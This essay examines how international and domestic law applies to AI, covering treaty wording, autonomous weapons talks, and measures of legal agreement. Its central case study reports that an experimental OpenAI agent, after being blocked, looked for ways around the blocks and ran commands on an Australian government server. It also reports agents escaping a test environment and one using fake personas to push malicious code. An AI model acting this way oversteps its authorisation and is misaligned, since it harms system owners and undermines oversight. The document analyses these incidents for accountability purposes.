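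Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, meaning it is necessary but not sufficient. The law does not cover much that matters, such as whether a model supports its users' long-term health. But they insist that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, and they accept that breaking the law is sometimes justified in less extreme cases. If so, obeying every law is not strictly necessary, and it would be more accurate to call compliance a strong presumption. One remedy they mention is to align models with international human rights where national law violates them. That seems sensible, but human rights are broad norms that need an adjudicator to supply the detail.

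Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that models are closely analogous to judges. A judge looks for patterns in precedents and a model finds them in its training data, and both then face new cases where the pattern could plausibly continue in several ways. Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory, in which principles guide the choice, with Constitutional AI, which trains a model to evaluate its own answers against a written list of principles. Caputo also pairs Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy with attempts to guide models by collections of decided cases. People who disagree about why privacy matters may still agree that one case resembles another. Principles and cases need each other, since "respect privacy" gives little guidance without examples, and a model needs some principle to tell which similarities between cases are relevant.

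The analogy is weaker for what happens after the decision. A losing party can often appeal a judge's ruling, and in common law countries the ruling can bind later judges. A model's answer normally doesn't bind other models. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could consult a shared database of earlier agents' reasoning, which would be closer to a system of precedent. But without a human court to review the entries, one agent's mistake could spread to all the others.

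### Short treaties and long ones

Even a good interpreter has to work with the text that states adopt. Because agents can read very long documents, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could write far more detailed treaties, with separate rules for particular military bases or data centres and conditional rules for future technologies. They recognise that governments may not agree on so much detail, and that longer texts can contain more contradictions. The history of chemical weapons treaties suggests that detail can also go out of date.

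*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) compares the Geneva Protocol of 1925 with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Protocol has about 350 words and bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar materials. On Canfil's account, states kept extending it to new weapons for five decades without amending it. The Convention has over 200 pages, but its lists of chemicals left out the novichok nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. After attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the Convention's members had to change the lists, which required Russia's cooperation.

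Both halves of the comparison need qualifying. The United States, which had not yet ratified the Protocol, used tear gas in Vietnam and denied that the Protocol covered it. In 1969 the UN General Assembly endorsed the broad reading by 80 votes to 3, but 36 states abstained. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list, so the Salisbury attack already violated it. The lists mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection.

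These complications arguably fit Canfil's theory better than the word counts do, because the theory is about the kind of wording, not its length. Canfil distinguishes vague terms, which have blurred edges, from general terms, which cover a broad category. "Reasonable" is vague, while "any gas" is general but fairly clear. A lawyer can often tell that a new substance is a gas even if nobody imagined it when the treaty was written. Each side can defend its own reading of a vague prohibition, but a general prohibition makes the broad reading more plausible.

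Canfil tested this in a $25,000 writing contest, in which 450 legal professionals in national security advised on whether a hypothetical new technology was legal. The experiment varied the precision of the treaty, the novelty of the technology, and whether the client was a government with a strong interest in a permissive answer. General wording made the lawyers more likely to agree with one another, even when the technology was new and the client wanted to be free to use it. The wording itself had some influence, and the lawyers also wanted to protect their clients from looking like violators. No real government was relying on their advice, but the experiment comes close to measuring determinacy directly because it tests whether lawyers working separately reach the same answer.

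For AI, this favours a rule such as "no party may use any AI system to shut down a hospital network", which would cover agents that nobody has built yet. A ban on models trained with more than a certain number of operations is more precise, but it would miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous. The result is much less useful for standards such as "reasonable measures" or due diligence, which are vague as well as general. An institution would have to specify what those standards require of states and keep revising the requirements.

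The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with detailed lists and a standing organisation that can change them. That seems a better model for AI than a very short treaty or a very long one. But the lists did not include novichoks until June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

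## A real case: an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's system

No treaty, tribunal or standing organisation has yet specified what states owe one another when a frontier AI agent misbehaves abroad. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, anyone judging the breach under international law had to start from general duties.

### What happened

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's statement. One of the model's tasks was to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person in Victorian communities on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a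 timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance.

There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. This happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the site had repeatedly blocked the agent and that the agent had looked for ways around the blocks.

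OpenAI noticed the breach only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier runs after a different incident. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it after nine days. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Four days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised and admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation.

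The direct harm seems small. OpenAI and the government have found no evidence that the agent opened patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". But the accounts don't quite match. OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, but later listed them among the things the model retrieved. Marles described the agents' contacts with three other Australian bodies as "entirely normal". OpenAI later reported that at one of these, Victoria's health department, its agents had used an exposed access key, and that it was unclear how much they should have been able to see. The government has not published its full review, so most of the public facts come from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question.

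Similar incidents came to light the next month. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) describes how OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking ability, escaped a closed environment on 9 July and two days later broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, because a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet.

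### Was it an act of the United States?

The rules of attribution are in the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001), which are not a treaty but which courts largely treat as custom. The question is whether OpenAI's conduct in running the agent counts as conduct of the United States. Four of the articles might apply:

- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armies and courts. OpenAI is a private company.
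- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison, when they act in that capacity. OpenAI sells services to the US government, but a supply contract does not give it public powers, and looking up Australian spending on skin medicines was not an exercise of any.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted this kind of control strictly in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Washington had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the Court did not attribute their abuses to it, because it had not been shown to have had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted looser "overall control" for organised armed groups. OpenAI would probably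 fall outside either test, since a government's power to regulate a company is not control over what the company does on a given day.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran became responsible for the occupation of the US embassy in this way, after its leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. No comparable American endorsement of the Medicare breach is known. President Trump's general dislike of AI guardrails would not amount to one.

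Most international lawyers would therefore agree that the breach was not an act of the United States. Evidence that American officials had ordered or directed the run could change that, but there is no sign of any. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that autonomous agents also got into sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Washington would be unlikely to direct.

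Legal responsibility for an agent's actions depends heavily on who runs it, as tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show. In these tests, which Mondaq also describes, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 sessions. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online personas to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute is part of the British government, so Article 4 applies to it. Britain couldn't escape responsibility merely by showing that the agent had exceeded its instructions, because under Article 7 a state is responsible even when its organs exceed their authority. A lawyer might still dispute whether an unplanned act by software is the institute's "conduct" at all. If the Medicare agent had belonged to a US agency, lawyers would have gone straight to the question of whether breaking into a server is a wrong.

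### Is sovereignty a rule or only a principle?

Everyone accepts that states are sovereign, but not everyone agrees that sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break. Some see it as only a principle behind narrower rules, such as the bans on using force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, takes the first position. Its Rule 4 forbids states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The experts agreed that an operation does so if it causes physical damage on the other state's territory or interferes with inherently governmental functions, and most would include a serious loss of functionality. They could not agree on lesser effects. Britain takes the second position. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy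 Wright, said he was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty currently prohibits any specific cyber activity beyond what the ban on intervention covers. The US Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, expressed a similar doubt in 2020. At the other extreme, the African Union's 2024 common position holds that any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another state's territory is unlawful, however slight the effects.

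Suppose a US agency had run the same agent on the same night. An adviser who followed the African Union would find a violation, while one who followed Wright would not, because an agent looking for statistics coerced nobody. Someone using the *Tallinn Manual* would have to decide whether reading files and leaving a test file behind interfered with a governmental function. Changing data so that patients could not claim benefits would clearly interfere with one, but nothing suggests that this portal stopped working. The question remains open because competent interpreters who agree on every fact reach different verdicts.

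To settle the dispute, states would therefore have to agree on a threshold. More facts about the server would not be enough. "Any unauthorised access to a government system" would be a fairly determinate threshold, but governments that spy online have an obvious reason to refuse it. The dispute does not directly affect this case, because on the usual view only states can violate sovereignty, and OpenAI's agent was not acting for a state.

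### Should the United States have prevented it?

A state can be responsible for failing to restrain a private company even though the company's acts are not the state's own. The Trail smelter tribunal held Canada responsible when fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and trees in Washington State. This duty therefore gives Australia its most promising argument, but the argument faces two difficulties even before the question of how careful the United States was.

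One question is whether the duty applies to cyber operations as binding law. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts wrote that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, but it listed this among voluntary norms. The Netherlands regards due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation, while New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a cyber-specific obligation had emerged. A government that holds New Zealand's view can still argue that the general duty in *Corfu Channel* was never limited to any technology, much as the International Court of Justice reasoned in its climate opinion.

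The other difficulty is that the harm may be too minor. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal required injury of "serious consequence", and the *Tallinn Manual* requires serious adverse consequences. A breach that Australia's deputy prime minister called relatively minor probably falls short. *Corfu Channel* has no such threshold, since the Court spoke of acts contrary to the rights of other states. But Australia must then name the right that the agent's act infringed, and the obvious candidate, sovereignty, is itself disputed.

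If Australia got past both, it would have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the danger, was able to act, and failed to take reasonable measures.

**Knowledge.** In *Corfu Channel*, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the waters, but it let Britain prove knowledge by inference if the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. It found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing, because Albania kept a close watch on the strait. American officials kept no such watch on OpenAI's training runs. The company did not know of the Medicare breach until August, so it is hard to see how the government could have known in June.

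Australia could argue instead that the United States should have known of the general risk. In 2007 the Court held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The *Tallinn Manual* experts accepted this kind of constructive knowledge for cyber operations too. The argument would be much stronger for a breach later in the year, because Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July and, by Mondaq's account, the intrusion was reported to the FBI. The law professor Ryan Calo made a similar point about companies in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), saying it should not be hard to prove that someone could have anticipated such an incident "now that it's begun to happen".

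The Court faulted Albania for failing to warn the approaching ships. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its server only in mid-September, so a warning in August would still have been useful. If American officials knew of the breach by then and said nothing, Australia would have an argument that does not depend on the events of June. The most important fact missing from the public record is when American officials learned of the breach.

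The United States could hardly claim that it lacked the capacity to act. Csernatoni and Pawlak, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, report that a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, which in effect disabled them for every customer. The directive governed access to finished models, so it does not prove that officials had the legal power to supervise an internal training run. But a state without that power can usually pass a law to create it.

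**Reasonable measures.** *Pulp Mills* gives the fullest account of what diligence involves. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills that would pollute their shared river. The Court required rules and enforcement, as the climate opinion also did. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, but does not specify what the assessment must contain. The Court left that to each state. Even if the requirement extended to AI, the United States could largely decide what to check before a developer runs an agent on the open internet.

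Uruguay won on most of the substance because Argentina did not prove that the mill had caused harmful pollution. But it lost on procedure because it had not notified the river commission of its plans in time. A state can therefore be in breach without proof of damage. The ruling helps Australia less than it might, because Uruguay's duty to notify came from a treaty about that river, and no comparable treaty covers AI agents.

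The *Trail Smelter* tribunal was far more specific. It required the smelter to use measuring instruments and set limits on sulphur emissions that varied with the season and the weather. It could do this because the two governments had asked it to decide what measures the smelter should adopt, and scientists had spent several years studying the fumes. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI agents under test.

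OpenAI's own reforms suggest one possible standard. IT-Online reports that the company has blocked live internet access in these research environments, so that models see stored copies of web pages, and that its present monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff. An agent limited to stored pages cannot break into the live server behind them, and inspectors would usually agree on whether a developer had complied. However, a company's adopting a precaution after an accident shows only that the precaution is feasible, and states may not have been obliged to require it beforehand. Developers might also object that some skills can only be tested on the live internet. Without an agreed measure, the duty rules out little more than complete indifference, but if states agreed on this measure or another, it would be much easier to judge what was reasonable.

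### Whose privacy?

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects individuals, not government departments, from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. Medicare spending totals are not normally anyone's private information. If the current account is right, the agent did not interfere with anyone's privacy, and few lawyers would dispute that. The answer could change if forensic investigators find that the agent copied patient records, or perhaps a staff member's login details.

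In that event, Australia would have the clearest duty. The UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 17 as requiring states to protect people against intrusions by private companies as well as by officials, and the patients are on Australian territory. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. An Australian patient could reasonably ask why the data wasn't moved earlier.

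A claim against the United States would be arguable at best. The covenant obliges each state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long read this to exclude people abroad. The Committee disagrees. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain owed privacy duties to two people living abroad whose messages its intelligence services might have intercepted, because the interference would have taken place in Britain. By analogy, the United States might owe such duties to people abroad whose records were copied to a server in California. But that case concerned a government's own surveillance, and it was decided under a different treaty, which does not bind the United States.

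### What international law requires of OpenAI

Under the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company should look for the human rights risks of its activities, try to prevent them, and help remedy any harm it causes. These expectations concern harm to people's rights, so they provide little direct guidance on an intrusion that exposed program files and aggregate statistics.

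The closest binding text is the Convention on Cybercrime (2001), to which both the United States and Australia belong. Each party must make it a crime to access a computer intentionally and without right. It must also be able to hold a company liable when poor supervision by someone in a leading position allowed a person under the company's authority to commit such a crime for the company's benefit. Running a model without its usual safeguards seems to fit "poor supervision", but the provision also requires a natural person to have committed the crime, and no one is known to have intended the June break-in. The treaty also binds states to pass laws, so a company can violate those laws but not the treaty itself.

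| Question | Answer for the Medicare breach | What would settle or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an act of the United States? | Settled: no | Evidence that officials directed the run |
| Would it violate sovereignty if a state did it? | Arguable | An agreed threshold for unauthorised access |
| Did the United States fail to prevent it? | Arguable, but probably not | When officials learned of the risk and the breach; an agreed precaution for testing agents |
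| Did it violate anyone's privacy? | Settled on present facts: no | A finding that the agent took personal data |
| Did OpenAI itself breach international law? | No binding duty applies | A treaty that binds companies, or one that makes states regulate them |

### What domestic law may already answer

National computer crime law prohibits this much more definitely. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, which means data behind an access control system. Applying it doesn't require a theory of sovereignty. The section can cover conduct abroad when the result occurs in Australia, so OpenAI's location is no defence in principle, though it would make evidence harder to collect.

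The difficulty is the mental element, because the prosecution must prove that a person intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore notes in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, its analysis of the incidents disclosed in July, that intent could be difficult to prove where a model acts on its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, finds that hacking law generally assumes human intent. The Code also lets Australian prosecutors attribute intention to a company whose culture tolerated or encouraged the offence, but they would need evidence of such a culture at OpenAI, and a research question about skin medicines does not provide it.

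American law has a similar gap. Mondaq's article suggests that a company which deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a model connected to the internet might be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's provision on reckless damage. But that offence also requires intentional access, so recklessness about the damage would not be enough. According to AFP, the law professor Gabriel Weil said in the newsletter *Transformer* that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. Civil claims, such as negligence, do not require intent.

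No court has applied any of this to the Medicare breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian Federal Police had not received a formal report of a crime or opened an investigation by November. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

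The delay in telling Australia was probably lawful, or at least neither developer thought otherwise. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could currently decide whether to notify. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and sent its email 29 days later. Albanese called the delay far too long but could cite no deadline. The government now plans to make reporting compulsory. If the law sets a limit in hours or days, it should be easy to judge whether a developer reported the next breach on time.

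The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by models they developed. The prosecution would not need to prove that anyone intended a break-in, but it and the company would have to argue about what steps were reasonable. Australia and the United States would face the same question under the duty of due diligence.

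## Autonomous weapons: is existing law enough?

Since 2014, governments have been meeting in Geneva to argue about precautions for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The talks are the longest real test of whether old norms are enough for new technology of this kind.

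Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), because a mine attacks whatever sets it off. Armies mostly use the more advanced kinds against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene.

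In early 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, partly because it would not let its model Claude run fully autonomous weapons. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that OpenAI then reached an agreement under which its system may not independently direct such weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "law" adds a restriction only if some law requires human control, and whether any does is one of the questions governments have been arguing about in Geneva.

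### Three duties and a bus

Humanitarian law imposes three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack, whatever the weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in the most detail. The United States and Turkey have not joined that protocol, but most governments also regard the basic duties as customary law.

Suppose an army is moving soldiers along a valley road in ordinary buses. An enemy commander launches a drone that will circle for six hours and attack whatever matches the target profile she has loaded, such as the shape and heat of a certain vehicle. (The bus is adapted from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).)

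The duty of distinction requires a commander to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If she sets a drone to attack anything that moves on a road, she breaks the law whatever it hits. If she sets it to attack only tanks, on a road with no other traffic, she almost certainly does not. Buses are a harder case. A bus is a military objective while the army uses it to carry soldiers and normally becomes a civilian object again afterwards, but the drone's sensors can't detect the change. If she knows that the buses go back to carrying villagers at noon, she may not leave the drone set to attack them until two. If she has good information that the army has taken the buses for the whole day, but it returns one early, whether she acted lawfully depends on whether she should have foreseen that.

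Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Striking a bus to kill one private would clearly be excessive if thirty schoolchildren were also on board. A strike on a general travelling with five civilians is harder to judge, even for a human pilot, because no treaty says how many civilian lives a general is worth. With the drone, the commander must also decide hours ahead, without knowing which bus it will find or who will be on board. In the ICRC's view, she must ensure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. A lawyer who put more weight on good faith could answer that she must judge the attack as a whole, on what she knew at the launch. The ICRC's reading would probably rule out the six-hour patrol, and the other reading might allow it.

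The duty of precautions requires her to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. If she has a working video link and switches it off for no reason, she breaches this duty. If the enemy is jamming the link, which is one of the main reasons to use an autonomous drone, she has to consider what else is feasible, perhaps a shorter flight or a different weapon. Armies usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in view of both humanitarian and military considerations, so the answer depends partly on how badly she needs to stop the buses.

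### Agreeing that the law applies

No government taking part in the talks seriously disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and the parties reaffirmed in 2019 that it does. They disagree about whether states need to add anything to that law.

The United States has mostly wanted guidance on the existing rules. It proposed a voluntary code of conduct at the convention's 2021 review conference, but the proposal received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In September 2026, its delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice, according to a transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate went further, saying that there was no convincing argument for any additional restriction and that each state should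 choose its own methods of human control.

There is a serious case for relying on existing law. General rules cover a new weapon as soon as it is built, and a ban adopted now might forbid a future weapon that would spare civilians. Russia's delegate argued along these lines, claiming that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm of an attack. The ICRC replies in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that civilians have not fared better in the most technologically sophisticated recent wars. Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, said in the UN transcript that a treaty would hardly be effective if the main producers of these weapons did not join it.

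The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects that users cannot adequately predict. The treaty would restrict all others by type of target, area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians, and would require effective human supervision. Around 100 countries support binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*. Austria's delegate argued in September that without legal clarity, states would develop a "myriad" of national interpretations.

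Both camps can accept that existing law applies, because a norm can apply to a case without settling it, or settle it in a way that someone dislikes. The ICRC makes both complaints about existing law. It considers unpredictable weapons already unlawful, since humanitarian law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A treaty would mainly make this prohibition explicit, so that developers and commanders would know it covers these weapons.

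The proposed ban on targeting people would go beyond existing law. Humanitarian law lets a soldier shoot an enemy soldier who is not wounded or surrendering, and no existing rule expressly forbids a machine to do the same. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a machine would not pose a significant risk of violations, for example by killing people who were trying to surrender. That risk is a good reason for a ban, but it does not make every use a violation. The ICRC also describes its proposed prohibitions as additional to existing law. Someone who thinks that norms are discovered could therefore find the ban on unpredictable weapons in existing law, but not the ban on targeting people, which states would have to create.

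### What the experts agreed in September

The convention's expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on "elements" for a possible instrument, and left the instrument's legal nature open. It adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. They include a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and paragraphs on accountability.

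The definition made it more determinate which systems count as autonomous weapons. It is based on what a system can do, and the group rejected proposals to base it on what the system was designed for. Some delegations were unsure about the phrase "specific group of targets", so the chair read an explanation into the record, which appears in another United Nations transcript. The phrase refers to targets that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system finds the members, the system remains within the definition. A drone sent against four trucks that an officer has identified at a bridge would presumably fall outside it, while one sent to find trucks of that type would fall inside. Institutions can supply this kind of detail, but a definition alone doesn't permit or forbid anything.

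The draft that the ICRC reviewed in August prohibited the use of autonomous weapons where nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires. It also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Brazil's delegate in the September transcript, the final text omits the prohibition and the references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway also regretted the loss of a requirement that humans authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets.

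If the prohibition on unpredictable weapons restates existing law, states that consider existing law sufficient should have found it easy to accept. Austria blamed its deletion on last-minute changes by a few unnamed delegations. Those delegations may have doubted that the prohibition was law, disliked its wording, or not wanted to help the campaign for a treaty. The public statements do not show which. Panama put on record that nobody may interpret the elements as incompatible with existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons, presumably to stop lawyers from later citing the deletion as evidence that those prohibitions do not cover autonomous weapons.

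The wording on human control is also less settled than the consensus suggests. Varella reports that in March the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The August draft used "human judgement and control", but the delegates who welcomed the final text spoke of "control and human judgement". This may be only a change of word order, and Norway's delegate still understood the text to mean that humans retain control. But a lawyer could argue that the new phrase requires only the judgement to be human.

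Before the text was adopted, Turkey said that "must" in it only reflects duties each state already has, and that the references to control and human judgement create no new standard. It added that accepting the text did not mean acknowledging that it reflects settled customary law. Such a statement makes the consensus much weaker evidence of the sense of obligation that custom requires. The following week, the ICRC welcomed the affirmation that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but noted that the report mostly recalled general principles and did not turn them into specific operational guidance.

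### The votes and the November conference

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus as the opponents, and China among those that abstained. The committee's first resolution on the subject passed by a similar margin in 2023, 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favour, according to *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter* in the German newspaper nd. But the 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report, so a government could support it without wanting a treaty.

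The parties to the convention then held their review conference from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

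The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a significant achievement but accepted that it might fall short. The new mandate at least aims at an instrument, which is some progress since 2021, when the same kind of opposition led to a mandate to consider "possible measures" for ten days the following year.

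This outcome is poor evidence about whether existing law is determinate. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what the great majority want. A government may oppose a rule because it is vague, because it is clear and inconvenient, or because a rival proposed it. The failure to agree on a treaty also does not show that existing law is sufficient, because the states with the most to lose used their veto to block one.

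Consensus is only part of the explanation. The General Assembly decides by majority, yet its 2024 resolution did not mandate treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes this to strong opposition from a small number of states, notably the United States. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They hesitate mainly because such a treaty would not bind the states whose weapons worry them most.

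The delegates' explanations are better evidence of how determinate the law is than their votes. The American delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that the experts had not had enough time to agree on how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, or on when a state should review a modified system. A government that considers existing law sufficient has little reason to exaggerate how uncertain that law is, although the remark also served as an argument for further talks without a treaty. The remark suggests that the duties have a settled core, which no delegation disputed, and a large unsettled area that includes many of the uses armies would find most valuable.

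### The blinding laser protocol

In 1995 the members of the same convention, also working by consensus, adopted Protocol IV, which banned blinding laser weapons in advance. Existing law already forbade arms that cause superfluous injury, but lawyers disagreed about whether that rule prohibited these lasers. A 1988 US Army legal opinion had concluded that using lasers against soldiers was lawful, on the view that blinding was no worse than the injuries permitted weapons caused.

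The protocol made that argument irrelevant. It forbids laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It defines the disability as sight worse than 20/200 on the standard eye chart, measured with both eyes, so two doctors would normally agree on whether an injury met the test. But the ban exempts blinding that occurs as a side effect of other military lasers, such as rangefinders, so people can still dispute whether a laser was "specifically designed" to blind.

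The ICRC cites the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that early prohibition works. The protocol does show that specific wording can settle a question a general principle left open. But few armies depended on these lasers, and the United States dropped its opposition to a ban shortly before the protocol was adopted. Autonomous weapons are already in use in several wars. Autonomy is also a way of operating many kinds of weapon, so it is much harder to isolate than one kind of injury.

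Some of the ICRC's proposals would be less definite than the laser ban. "Unpredictable" is a matter of degree, so two engineers could test the same drone and disagree about whether it was predictable enough. The proposed ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" is more definite. Its wording closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty, though members of that treaty still disagree about vehicle mines that are sensitive enough for a person to set off.

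Neither ban would clearly resolve the case of the bus, because the drone's profile describes a vehicle and the doubt is about how people are using the bus. Another ICRC proposal, which appeared in earlier drafts but not in the August one, would resolve it. Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus is never military by nature, so the commander could not set the drone to attack buses, and nobody would need to ask what she should have foreseen. But the rule would also forbid some attacks that humanitarian law now allows, including one on a bus full of soldiers, so a government could understand the rule and still reject it.

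## Do judges and AI models agree when they apply the same norm?

Delegates in Geneva could all accept that existing law applies to autonomous weapons without knowing whether their own lawyers would decide the bus case the same way. In principle, a researcher can easily test such agreement by giving the same cases to several people or AI models separately and counting how often they reach the same verdict. Canfil's writing contest did something similar for treaty wording. Other researchers have tested judges and AI models, though mostly for other purposes.

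### Counting agreement

Suppose two readers each judge 100 cases under the same norm and agree on 80 of them. If each calls 70 cases unlawful, much of this agreement could be coincidence. Two readers who ignored the facts and kept to those proportions at random would both say "unlawful" in about 49 cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "lawful" in about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

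κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when most cases are easy. If each reader calls 95 of the 100 cases unlawful and they agree on 92, chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is only about 0.16. The readers barely agree on which cases are the exceptions. But they give the same verdict on most cases, so the norm is determinate in the sense that matters here, and a developer could plan around it. It is therefore best to report both kappa and the raw agreement rate. Both also depend on which cases the researcher picks, and disputes that reach a court are harder than average.

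Court records rarely allow this calculation, because usually only one judge or panel decides each case. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* shows how little judges' overall voting rates reveal about how often they disagree. In the 2000 to 2009 terms of the US Supreme Court, Justice Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side 29% of the time and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those two rates are consistent with disagreement in as few as 33% of cases or as many as 91%.

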